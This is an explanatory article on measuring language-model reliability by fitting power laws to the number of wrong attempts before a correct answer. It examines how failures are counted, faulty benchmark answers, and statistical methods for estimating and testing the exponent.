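# Power-law fits to failure counts as a reliability measure for language models

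## What a power-law fit to failure data measures

The failure decay rate describes how rare long runs of wrong answers are when a language model attempts questions repeatedly. To measure it, a tester gives the model a set of questions with known answers and counts the wrong attempts it makes on each question before the right one. Small counts are normally common and large counts rare. If the frequencies follow a power law, the failure decay rate is the exponent that describes how steeply they fall as the count increases. A higher rate means that long runs of failure are rarer.

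People want such a number because accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on the first attempt, treats every miss alike. A model whose second choice was correct loses as much credit as one that would have given a thousand wrong answers first. The difference matters to anyone who plans to check the output and ask again, because only the first miss can be fixed in a reasonable number of tries.

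*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks for users, found minimal improvement in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, and that better accuracy did not guarantee better reliability on complex real-world tasks. The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed inputs, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how bad a failure can get). The failure count is much narrower. It measures how many wrong answers come before the right one and ignores how much harm each would do, so a harmless formatting error and a deleted file each add one to the count.

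### The failure count

An item is one test question or prediction task with a known correct answer. An item's failure count, X, is the number of wrong attempts before the first correct one. A model that names Sydney, then Melbourne, then Canberra as the capital of Australia has a failure count of 2 on that item. If the first attempt is right, X is zero, so accuracy is the share of items with X = 0.

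The table gives invented counts for two models on the same ten items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 35 | 600 |

Both models have an accuracy of 60 per cent, but model A makes 12 wrong attempts in total and model B makes 640, of which 600 are on item 10. A user who allows ten attempts per item gets correct answers to all ten items from A and to eight from B. With a hundred attempts per item, B answers nine correctly and would still need about 500 more attempts to answer item 10.

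Model B's average of 64 failures per item is not much help either, because it isn't close to any of the ten counts. Nine items lie below it, most of them at zero, and one lies far above. A useful summary of such counts has to describe how large values become rarer as they increase, which is what the power law is used for.

### The power law and its slope

Many quantities cluster around a typical value, but some do not. Newman contrasts human heights with the populations of towns in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. When a quantity varies as widely as town populations do, its average can be correct but nearly useless. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) report in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that the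 average population of an American city, town or village in the 2000 census was 8,226, but that a large fraction of Americans live in cities larger by several orders of magnitude. Model B's failure counts look similarly skewed.

A quantity follows a power law when the probability of a value x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. For failure counts:

P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α, called the failure decay rate, measures how quickly items become rarer as their failure count rises. With α = 2, doubling the failure count makes items a quarter as common, so there are a quarter as many items with exactly 20 failures as with exactly 10. With α = 3, doubling the count makes them an eighth as common.

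Ten items are far too few to show any of this. Given many thousands, a tester can work out the share of items at each failure count and plot the shares on a log-log plot, a graph on which both axes are logarithmic, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at equal distances. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows what to expect:

log P(X = x) = −α log x + constant

A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a plot of frequency against failure count with logarithmic axes. The steeper the line, the faster frequency falls as the failure count rises. Suppose that one item in 1,000 has exactly 10 failures and one in 50,000 has exactly 100. The count is 10 times larger and the frequency is 50 times smaller, so α is log 50 divided by log 10, or about 1.7.

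The formula cannot hold for every value of x. It gives infinity at x = 0, and zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Real data usually depart from the line at small positive values too. Clauset and colleagues therefore apply the law only above a minimum value, x_min, and call that part of the distribution the tail. When researchers write that failure counts "follow a power law", they nearly always mean the tail.

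The fit leaves out the items a model solves at the first attempt, which are the items that make up its accuracy. Two models can therefore have the same α and fail at very different rates. If one model is right first time on 95 per cent of items and another on 50 per cent, and the failures of both follow the same power law from one failure upwards, runs of 100 or more failures are ten times as common with the second model, although the two lines have the same slope. α describes how the number of failures varies among the items a model fails at least once. Working out how common failures are also requires the accuracy or some other point on the curve.

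A straight-looking line is also weaker evidence of a power law than it appears. Clauset and colleagues warn that we can rarely, if ever, be certain that data come from a power law, and can usually claim only that the data are consistent with one. Newman makes a similar point with examples. Sightings of North American bird species span more than five orders of magnitude but probably follow a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity has a bell-shaped distribution), and the sizes of forest fires may follow a power law only up to a cutoff.

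### How a power law differs from an exponential

The natural alternative to a power law is an exponential. If every attempt at every item had a 5 per cent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, the probability of exactly x failures before the first success would be 0.05 × 0.95^x. Each additional failure multiplies the probability by 0.95. In a power law, the probability shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of failures grows by a fixed factor, so it falls by the same factor from 10 failures to 100 as from 100 to 1,000.

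The two can look alike over a short range. The next table scales both so that the frequency at 10 failures is 1, then lists their frequencies at higher failure counts.

| Exact failure count | Power law, α = 2 | Exponential, 5% chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | about 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 10^(−22) |

The power law and the exponential agree almost exactly at 100 failures. At 1,000 failures, the power law still predicts one item for every 10,000 items with 10 failures, while the exponential predicts practically none. On a log-log plot, the power law is a straight line and the exponential bends downwards ever more steeply.

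Newman calls this property "scale-free" and proves that only power laws have it. His starting point is the requirement that stretching x by any factor b should multiply the probability by some number g(b) that does not depend on x:

p(bx) = g(b) p(x)

Setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Substituting this back, differentiating with respect to b and then setting b = 1 gives x p′(x) = [p′(1)/p(1)] p(x), so the slope of log p against log x is a constant, −α. His example is a set of computer files in which 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, and 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files.

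Under the exponential, the next attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success however many times the model has already failed. Under a power law, that chance falls with each failure, so the expected further wait grows. After x failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is roughly (α − 1)/x. With α = 2, it drops from around one in ten after 10 failures to one in a thousand after 1,000. An item still unsolved after 10 attempts then has about an even chance of being unsolved after 20, and an item still unsolved after 1,000 has about an even chance of being unsolved after 2,000.

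A power law can appear even if the model does not get worse with successive attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, and that the power law appears only across a set of problems of unequal difficulty.

### Two exponents for one distribution

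There are two ways to plot the same failure counts, and they give different slopes. One can plot the share of items with exactly x failures, P(X = x), or the share with x failures or more, P(X ≥ x). The second quantity is the sum of the first over all counts from x upwards. Replacing the sum by an integral, which is a close approximation when x is large, gives

P(X ≥ x) ≈ C/(α − 1) × x^(−(α − 1))

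where C is the constant of proportionality in the original law. The result is again a power law, but its exponent is α − 1, so the line is shallower by exactly one.

The reason is that "or more" covers a wider range of counts as x grows. There are ten times as many whole numbers between 100 and 200 as between 10 and 20, which partly offsets the rarity of each. With α = 2, items with exactly 100 failures are 100 times rarer than items with exactly 10, but items with at least 100 are only about ten times rarer than items with at least 10. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and their cumulative plot has a slope of 1.5. He still prefers the cumulative plot because it doesn't require binning the data and makes better use of the values in the tail.

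The two exponents are easy to confuse. An unexplained exponent of 1.5 could mean α = 1.5, which implies an infinite average failure count, or α = 2.5, which implies a finite one, because the average is finite only when α is above 2. Work on repeated sampling, in which a model attempts each problem many times and researchers record how many problems it eventually solves, generally uses the cumulative exponent. The exponent b in Schaeffer and colleagues describes how the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k grows, for large k. A problem is still unsolved after k attempts exactly when its failure count is k or more, so b equals α − 1 if the attempts are independent. From here on, α is the exponent of P(X = x).

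### The Survival Game

Jingtao Zhan and colleagues, at Tsinghua and Renmin universities in China, proposed the measure in February 2025 under the name Survival Game. They took the idea from natural selection, in which a species facing a new problem has a limited number of attempts to solve it before dying out. They define intelligence as the ability to find a solution within such a limit, and count fewer failures as more intelligence. The definition doesn't depend on how human the answers look or how the subject reaches them, so in principle it applies to animals, people and search engines as well as language models. The measure is also specific to a task, so a system can do well on handwritten digits and badly on law.

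The Survival Game is primarily a measure of intelligence, but Zhan and colleagues also use it to judge whether a system needs supervision. They hold that a system can reliably find solutions by trial and error, and may operate without supervision, if its failure counts have a finite average and a finite spread. For a power law, this requires α above 3. If the average is finite but the spread is not, they consider autonomous operation risky, because the number of failures varies so much from one case to the next that someone has to keep watch.

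Using α as a measure of reliability depends on this second claim, which one can accept and still think that intelligence is something else. The claim needs its own argument because a run of failures in the test ends when the tester, who knows the correct answer, sees it appear. A system that works alone has to recognise the correct answer for itself, and a failure count doesn't measure whether it can. The gap between reliability in the test and reliability when working alone may be small for a program that must pass a fixed set of checks, but it is probably large for a legal opinion.

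The word "reliability" may also lead readers to confuse this power law with an older one from engineering. According to *Duane plots*, a page in NIST's engineering-statistics handbook, J. T. Duane observed in 1964 that a machine's average time between failures, measured from the start of testing, tended to rise along a straight line on log-log paper as engineers tested and improved the machine. Duane's slope describes how one system fails less often with more testing time, whereas α describes how an unchanging model's failures are distributed over many different items.

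## How a failure is counted for each item

A tester can find an item's failure count by reading the model's scores for all possible answers, or by asking the model repeatedly until it gets the item right. The two methods can give very different counts for the same item.

### Counting by rank

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts failures using the scores a system gives to its possible answers. An image classifier scores every category, a search engine scores every document, and a language model scores every word in its vocabulary. The paper ranks these candidates from highest score to lowest and treats the ranking as the order in which the system would try them. The failure count is the position of the reference answer, the single stored answer that counts as correct, minus one. If a search engine ranks the right document 40th, the count is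 39.

Nobody can list and score every possible proof or program, so for longer answers the researchers go through the reference answer word by word. They give the model the question and the first n words of the reference answer, then count the words in the vocabulary that the model scores higher than word n + 1. (Strictly, these are tokens, the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text.) For the next count, they add the true word n + 1 to the input, even if the model would have written a different word. Their tests of general writing have no question, so the input is the opening of a human-written article, typically at least 1,000 words, to give the model enough context. When an answer must follow a fixed format, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, they put several examples before the question to show the format.

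Each item is a single word position, not a whole question, so a 200-word solution contributes 200 failure counts and a one-number answer contributes one or two.

The main advantage of ranking is that it takes little compute. One prediction scores the whole vocabulary, so every item gets an exact count, and a count of 5,000 takes no more compute than a count of zero.

### Counting by repeated sampling

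The alternative is to sample complete answers from the model, with some randomness, until a checker accepts one. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* to find questions worth auditing. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, up to five attempts at each of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written question set. The checker accepted no answer on 98 of the questions, so their failure counts are known only to be at least five. The attempts also differed, because the model could use tools only on the fifth.

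Sampling tests whole answers, and any valid answer can count as a success if the checker is good enough. But when an item's success probability is one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand complete answers to get one success. In practice, testers limit the number of attempts, which complicates the estimate of α.

### One item counted both ways

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.50, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.15 and all other answers a combined 0.05. Only Sydney ranks above Canberra, the correct answer, so the rank count is 1.

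Under sampling, each draw has a 0.30 chance of being right, so the failure count is zero in 30 per cent of runs and five or more in about 17 per cent. The average count is (1 − p)/p, or about 2.3, where p is the chance of success on each draw. These numbers differ from the ranked-list count because the list contains Sydney once, whereas a sampling run can produce it four times in a row.

The gap can be much wider, because the rank count doesn't depend on how much more probable the wrong answer is. If the model gives Sydney 0.98 and Canberra 0.01, with the last 0.01 spread over other cities, the rank count is still 1 but the average sampling count is 99.

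The average sampling count can never be smaller than the rank count, provided the draws use the same probabilities as the ranking. If r answers rank above the reference answer, each has a probability of at least p, so those answers and the reference together have a probability of at least (r + 1)p. That total cannot exceed 1, which gives

r ≤ (1 − p)/p

and the right-hand side is the average sampling count. The two are equal only if the model divides all its probability evenly among the r + 1 answers.

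Testers often use a setting called temperature to adjust the probabilities before sampling, which makes the most likely answers more or less dominant. This changes the sampling count but not the ranking. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its top answer, so on an item with a rank count of 1 it would answer Sydney no matter how many times it was sampled.

A rank count suits a user who can rule out each wrong answer and ask for the next candidate. The sampling count better describes the situation of a user who just presses "try again".

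### What the rank count measures in a language task

In a language task, the rank count measures how well a model predicts one word that a person wrote, given that everything before it is correct. Predicting that word is very different from solving the task.

In a coding item, a model might rank "total" first and "result" twelfth as the name of a variable that the human programmer called "result". The procedure never runs the program, so the rank count is 11 even though a program that used "total" throughout would run just as well. Once the tester has supplied "result", the model can copy the name wherever it comes up again, so those later positions tend to have counts of zero.

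The procedure can also overstate a model's reliability. If a model ranks the reference word first at 99 per cent of positions in a 200-word proof, it has about 198 counts of zero and two small failures. But if its errors are independent, its chance of matching all 200 words without help is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Some departures from the reference would be harmless changes of wording, and others would ruin the proof. The rank count cannot distinguish them, because the tester returns the model to the reference text after every word.

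Zhan and colleagues argue that the human's next word is a fair target for general writing because developers train these systems to imitate human text. That argument is reasonable for a test of imitation but weaker for code and mathematics, because users there care whether the answer works, and even a perfect predictor of human text would sometimes rank the word a person wrote far down the list.

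### Elementary arithmetic and competition mathematics

The paper's oddest result is that models look worse at elementary arithmetic than at competition mathematics. Zhan and colleagues tested models of up to about 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on primary-school problems from CMath and GSM8K and on competition problems from MATH. The models were far from the threshold of α = 2 on the school problems but were approaching it on the competition problems. Zhan and colleagues conclude that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and that AI differs greatly from human intelligence.

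That conclusion is hard to reconcile with ordinary test scores from the same period. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of frontier models on GSM8K at about 95 per cent. Although the paper also found that these models still make real mistakes on elementary word problems, a model that could hardly add would score far lower.

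The answer format is a more likely explanation. The reference answer in CMath and GSM8K is a number, usually of no more than two digits, and the test as described asks for it straight after the question, so the model has to do the whole calculation in one prediction. Vendrow and colleagues instead told most of their models to reason step by step before answering. In MATH the reference answer is a full written solution, so the tester shows the model all the working before it has to predict the last line.

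The set of plausible wrong answers also differs between direct answers and written solutions. Suppose a model that must answer without writing out its steps can tell only that the answer has two digits. If its vocabulary stores each number as one entry, there are 90 candidates with similar scores, and the correct one could rank anywhere among them. Failure counts would then spread almost evenly from 0 to 89, which on a log-log plot is a nearly flat line with α close to zero. If the vocabulary splits numbers into digits, the flat stretch runs only from 0 to 9. Neither pattern is much evidence of how the model would do if it could write out its steps. In a written solution, most positions hold connecting words, repeated symbols and copied expressions, with one or two obvious candidates.

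Those easy positions can also make the results look better without changing the slope. Zhan and colleagues interpret the results partly by where the points fall relative to two boundaries, x^(−2) and x^(−3). Of two models with the same α, the more accurate one has the lower line, which can be enough to move a point across a boundary. If failures follow α = 1.5 from one failure upwards, the point for exactly 100 failures lies above the x^(−2) boundary for a model that misses half of all words at the first attempt, and below it for one that misses 5 per cent.

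The pattern is similar in the paper's question-answering results. On MMLU-Pro, where the model picks one of ten options, α is below 1. It is somewhat higher on two sets of factual questions whose answers are several words long. To separate arithmetic ability from answer format, one could let the model write out its working on the school problems and count wrong final numbers, or hide the working on the competition problems.

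### The Scale-Invariance Assumption

Zhan and colleagues recognize that a task can have many valid answers, but they use a single reference because checking every attempt, at a proof for example, would take too many resources. They justify this with the Scale-Invariance Assumption, which holds that the number of failures before any valid solution, X, follows a power law, and that the number before the reference solution, X\*, is proportional to X.

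If both claims are true, the two counts have the same α. The proof takes one line. Let X\* = kX for some constant k, and let P(X = x) = Cx^(−α) above some minimum. Then

P(kX = x) = P(X = x/k) = C(x/k)^(−α) = Ck^α x^(−α)

The constant k has moved into the factor in front and the exponent is unchanged. With k = 5, every count is five times larger, so the line on the log-log plot moves to the right and keeps its slope. (The proof treats counts as continuous, since 5X can only be a multiple of five.)

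Zhan and colleagues support the power-law claim with their own plots and a theoretical argument. They say they have not verified the proportionality claim and leave that to future work.

There is reason to doubt that this relation holds exactly. If the first attempt is valid but differs from the reference, as with the program that uses "total" in place of "result", X is zero and X\* is positive, so X\* cannot be a constant multiple of X. In open-ended tasks a capable model will produce many such attempts, and each one adds a positive count unrelated to the difficulty of finding a solution.

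The proof also concerns attempts at complete solutions, whereas the language experiments count words ranked above the next word. Even if X\* were exactly proportional to X, the paper would still need an argument connecting the number of failed proofs to the ranks of individual words in one proof, and it doesn't give one. It does show, without any assumption, that X\* is never smaller than X for complete solutions. The reference is itself a valid solution, so the search for any valid solution must end by the time the reference appears.

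### When the factor varies between items

A constant factor k is unrealistic because some items have many more acceptable answers than others. "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer, so k is 1, while a request for an essay has so many acceptable answers that a model may never produce the stored one. We therefore let the factor K vary from item to item, so that X\* = KX.

If K is independent of X, each group of items with the same K has its own line with the same slope. Adding the groups together gives, for large x,

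P(X\* ≥ x) ≈ c × E[K^(α−1)] × x^(−(α−1))

where c is a constant and E[K^(α−1)] is the average of K^(α−1) over all items. As long as very large values of K are rare enough, this average is finite and α survives. If K has a power-law tail of its own with an exponent below α, the average is infinite and X\* takes the exponent of K. The measured α would then describe how the number of acceptable answers varies between items and say nothing about how the model's failures are distributed.

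The exponent also depends on whether K is independent of X. Harder problems often have longer solutions, which can be written in more ways, so K may grow with X. If K grows as the square root of X, then X\* grows as X^1.5, and the exponent becomes 1 + (α − 1)/1.5. The table shows the effect on a true α of 2.5.

| How the factor K behaves | α for any valid solution | α for the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
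| The same for every item | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Varies between 1 and 100, independent of X | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Independent of X, power-law tail with exponent 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Grows as the square root of X | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Even the harmless case in the second row can give a misleading fit over a short range. The line for items with K = 100 becomes straight at counts 100 times higher than the line for items with K = 1, so a fit to counts between 10 and 100 may include some groups whose lines are still curved.

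The same algebra shows why α from ranks need not match α from sampling. Random variation in a sampling run is a light-tailed factor, so it doesn't change the slope. But if the probability of the answer at rank r falls as r^(−1.5), the average sampling count grows as r^1.5, and a rank exponent of 2.5 becomes a sampling exponent of 2.0. Comparing a rank-based α with one from a repeated-sampling study is therefore unsafe unless someone has measured both on the same items.

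To test the assumption directly, a tester could record X and X\* for each item and plot one against the other on logarithmic axes. Proportional counts would lie around a line of slope 1, with the same scatter at small and large counts. In coding tasks with automatic tests, a computer can check every attempt, but X\* is hard to measure because a model may never reproduce a particular 50-line program, however many attempts it gets. The test is practical mainly for short answers with a few valid forms, but a tester could list those forms and would not need the assumption.

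### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

The reference answer is also sometimes wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a ratio involving the angles between stars. Its reference answer is −√2, but according to Ansari and colleagues the correct value is 2 − √2. A model that solves the problem correctly every time will never match the reference answer, so every attempt counts as a failure.

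Items like this are concentrated in the tail. Physicists reviewed the 98 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had no accepted answer in up to five attempts. They found a defective question or reference in 86, a correct answer rejected by the grader in 4, and an error by the model in only 8. On PHYBench, another physics set, 56 of 100 questions remained unsolved after five attempts, and the reviewers attributed 3 of these to model errors. Most of the rest were due to a grading program that compared formulas by their written form. For example, it gave P/(3√6) no credit because the stored answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

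These figures come from difficult physics questions and a very strong model, and the reviewing was imperfect. Reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI. Two reviewers checked 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, and a third review settled those disagreements. Still, it would take many reviewing mistakes to close the gap between 86 and 8.

Error rates across whole benchmarks are usually lower. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 5.3 per cent of 69,168 items, with rates from 0.6 to 18.2 per cent in individual sets. The audit reviewed only items that at least one strong model had missed. An error rate of a few per cent is often tolerable when measuring accuracy, but in the tail faulty items can outnumber genuine failures, because genuine failures become rarer as the failure count rises and faulty items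 do not.

Suppose a model attempts 10,000 items and its genuine failure counts follow a power law with α = 3. If 1,000 items have at least 10 failures, then 10 items have at least 100. Now add 50 items with wrong references, about 0.5% of the total, each of which the model fails more than 100 times. The two counts rise to 1,050 and 60. Most of the items with at least 100 failures are now faulty, and the slope between the two points implies an α of about 2.2. Stopping the fit at 100 failures excludes these 50 items, but it also excludes the items with the most genuine failures and keeps any faulty items with counts between 10 and 100.

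The distortion is likely to grow as models improve. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find items where stronger models agreed with the reference answer less often than weaker ones. Of the flagged items, 81 per cent were mislabelled or had no single best answer, against 3 per cent of the others, although another language model, not a human expert, made most of those judgements. A better model has a higher failure count on such items. Its genuine failures are also rarer, so bad reference answers make up more of its tail and lower its α more than they would for a weak model.

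Ambiguous questions inflate the failure count less when there are few answers to choose from. An estimated 5.5 per cent of the questions in *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge of UK public health guidance, are ambiguous or invalid. In most of these, another option was as good as the stored answer, so according to the paper the stored answer should still be among a model's most likely guesses. Such a question adds a failure or two. Open-ended questions add more, because the model may go through dozens of acceptable phrasings before it reaches the stored one. Vendrow and colleagues found problems with up to 30 per cent of the items in reading-comprehension sets, largely because nobody could list all the acceptable responses.

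Two of the sets that Zhan and colleagues used, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, have known faults. Land and Bikel traced errors in later benchmarks back to both. Vendrow and colleagues sampled 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one more. (Elsewhere they give the error rate for GSM8K as 5 per cent, which is lower than 27 in 300.) Label errors probably explain little of the poor arithmetic result, since models forced to answer without working through the problem would have got many questions wrong anyway.

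The tail contains few items, so checking it by hand is feasible. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, and found that label noise caused more than half of the models' failures on most of their 15 benchmarks. They treat their counts of faulty questions as a lower bound, because the method misses any faulty question for which every model's answer matched the stored one.

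## How the exponent is estimated from the counts

Zhan and colleagues estimated α by fitting a straight line to the log-log plot of their failure counts, using only the points between 10 and 100, and took its slope as the failure decay rate. They did this for models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, code and general text. R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, was very close to 1, and they called the fit "near perfect".

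They also report that the points curve downwards more and more steeply below 10 failures and scatter above 100.

The scatter is to be expected because few items have high failure counts. If α is 2 and 10,000 items have exactly 10 failures, about 100 items have exactly 100 and only about one has exactly 1,000, so the position of the points far to the right is mostly chance. More data would reduce the scatter but would not straighten the bend below 10, which is part of the distribution's shape.

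### Why regression misweights the points

Ordinary regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. It gives every point the same weight, although some points on this plot are much less precise than others. If n items share a failure count, chance typically moves n by about √n, which moves its logarithm by about 1/√n. A point based on 10,000 items is therefore uncertain by about 1 per cent, and one based on four items by about 50 per cent.

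Most of the points are also at the noisy end. Of the 91 whole numbers from 10 to 100, 51 are 50 or larger, but with α = 2 those 51 points hold only 11 per cent of the items in the window.

Failure counts that no item has also distort the regression. They drop out because the logarithm of zero is undefined, while neighbouring counts that a single item has by chance stay in, so the tail looks fatter than it is. Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, warn that such empty bins introduce an important bias.

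Clauset and colleagues tested line fitting on 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum value of 1. A line fitted to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5 with a stated error of 0.1, so the estimate was off by ten times its stated error. Using wider bins for larger values gave 1.5 again. Lines fitted to the cumulative plot gave closer estimates, 2.37 and 2.57, but these were still off by several times their stated errors. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds that line fits to logarithmic data "can be grossly erroneous".

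The bias is probably much smaller in the fits of Zhan and colleagues. They count failures at every word position, so they have a lot of data, and they stop at 100, before empty bins become common. An R² near 1 also suggests that the points in the window have little noise. On a benchmark of a few hundred questions, with one failure count per question, the same procedure could easily be as far off as in the test above.

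### Maximum likelihood

The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the α that makes the observed counts most probable. It needs no histogram, and each item has the same weight. If we treat the counts as continuous, a power law above x_min has the density

p(x) = (α − 1)/x_min × (x/x_min)^(−α)

Multiplying the densities of all n observed counts gives their joint probability. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to α and setting the result to zero gives the estimate and its standard error:

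α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

standard error ≈ (α̂ − 1)/√n

Failure counts are whole numbers, so the exact version uses a sum instead of an integral. The probability of x becomes x^(−α)/ζ(α, x_min), where ζ(α, x_min) is the sum of k^(−α) over all whole numbers k from x_min upwards, and a computer has to find the best α numerically. Clauset and colleagues approximate it by replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the continuous formula for α̂. They found this accurate to about 1 per cent once x_min is 6 or more. Without the ½, the formula can be badly wrong at small counts. It returned 4.46 for the 10,000 numbers with a true exponent of 2.5.

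Suppose five items have 10, 12, 15, 22 and 60 failures, and x_min is 10. Dividing each count by x_min − 0.5, or 9.5, and adding the natural logarithms of the results gives 3.42, so α̂ is 1 + 5/3.42, or about 2.5. The standard error is about 0.65, so five items are too few to tell whether α is above 2.

This formula assumes that the counts have no upper limit, so it is wrong for a window that closes at 100. If the true α is 2 and someone applies the formula only to counts between 10 and 100, it gives about 2.34, because it treats the absence of larger counts as evidence that they are rare. Corral and Deluca give the likelihood for a range with two ends, a and b. Per item, and leaving out a constant, it is

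ln[(α − 1)/(1 − r^(α−1))] − α ln(g/a)

where r is a/b and g is the geometric mean of the counts. A computer can maximise this easily, since α is the only unknown. Anyone who wants to keep the window of 10 to 100 should use this version.

### Choosing the window

Zhan and colleagues chose the range 10 to 100 because the points look straight there. Clauset and colleagues regard choosing by eye as subjective and sensitive to noise, and propose a rule for setting the lower end, x_min. For each possible x_min, they fit α to the counts above it and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law. They then choose the x_min with the smallest gap. If x_min is too low, the gap is large because the lowest counts don't follow the law. If it is too high, the gap grows because few items remain and the data curve varies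 more by chance.

Setting x_min too low is worse than setting it too high, because in simulations the error in the estimate of α grew quickly as x_min fell below its true value and only slowly as it rose above. The rule for choosing x_min worked well when the tail contained at least about 1,000 observations.

The rule for choosing x_min does not always work. Corral and Deluca report simulations in which the data had a power-law tail but the rule placed x_min far below it, making the fit so poor that the test rejected the power law. They also found that extending the rule to choose an upper end point gives very unstable results. Their own method tries many pairs of end points, keeps those where the fit passes a test, and then selects the range that is widest or contains the most data.

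For failure counts, the upper limit of 100 is harder to justify than the lower limit of 10. A lower limit is necessary because the power law fails at small counts. The only reason to stop at 100 is that the points scatter, which is a problem for regression but not for maximum likelihood. With α = 2, about 9 per cent of the items with 10 or more failures have more than 100. These items provide the most information about the slope, and without them a tester needs about three times as many items to reach the same precision.

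### Why R² is high for curves that are not power laws

An R² near 1 is weak evidence for a power law, because other shapes can score nearly as high. On logarithmic axes, the slope of an exponential steepens tenfold between 10 and 100 failures, yet a straight line fitted to that curve over the same range, with no noise, has an R² of 0.92. Any curve that falls steadily will score highly, because most of the variation is the fall from left to right. Clauset and colleagues note that a low R² can count against a power law but is rare in practice, whatever the true distribution.

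A log-normal distribution is harder to detect. Its density is proportional to

(1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²))

and its slope on a log-log plot at any point x, with the sign reversed, is

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

If σ is large, the local exponent changes very slowly. With μ = 0 and σ = 3, it is 1.26 at 10 failures and 1.51 at 100. A regression over the window gives a slope of 1.40 with an R² of 0.999, so most people would see the plot as a straight line.

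An exponent of 1.40 implies an infinite average failure count, but the average of this log-normal is e^(4.5), or about 90. The local exponent continues to rise beyond the window and passes 2 at about 8,100 failures. About one item in 740 has more failures than that, and these items contribute half of the average. The fit accurately describes counts between 10 and 100, but the average it implies is wrong.

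The next table compares the local exponents of four curves. The shifted power law has probabilities proportional to (x + 10)^(−2), and the exponential has a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt.

| Curve | At 10 failures | At 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Log-normal, μ = 0, σ = 3 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Shifted power law | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
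| Exponential | 0.5 | 5.1 | 51 | 513 |

The bend that Zhan and colleagues saw below 10 failures fits either the log-normal or the shifted power law, because both get steeper as the count rises from 1 to 10. The shifted power law eventually straightens while the log-normal keeps bending, but this difference shows up mainly above 100 failures, in the range they left out of their fit.

Enough data would distinguish the log-normal from a straight line inside the window. By a rough calculation, its curvature would exceed two standard errors with around 9,000 independent failure counts between 10 and 100.

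### Testing the power law against its rivals

Clauset and colleagues replace R² with two tests. The first asks whether the data could plausibly have come from a power law at all:

1. Fit x_min and α to the data and record the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted law.
2. Generate many artificial data sets of the same size. Above x_min, draw values from the fitted power law, and below it, draw from the real data.
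3. Fit each artificial data set from scratch and record its distance from its own fitted law.
4. Calculate the share of artificial data sets with a larger distance than the real one. This share is the p-value.

They rule out the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial data sets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places. Step 3 must refit α to each artificial data set because α was also fitted to the real data, which made that fit closer.

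A high p-value is weak support for a power law when there are few items. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, all starting at 15. All three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot, and on average all three passed the test. The test ruled out the log-normal and the exponential only when the samples were larger.

The second test compares the power law with a named rival. It fits both to the same counts and adds up the differences in log-likelihood:

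R = Σ [ln p_power(x_i) − ln p_rival(x_i)]

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. The test also estimates how much R varies by chance, and if R is too close to zero given that variation, the data can't separate the two. One common rival is a power law multiplied by an exponential cut-off. It includes the pure power law as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and the test must be adjusted for that.

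The second test is often inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues ran both tests on 24 data sets that researchers had linked to power laws. They rated the support as good for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, meaning that the power law fitted and no rival was plausible. They could not separate a power law from a log-normal for citations to scientific papers, even with 415,229 papers, about 3,500 of them in the tail.

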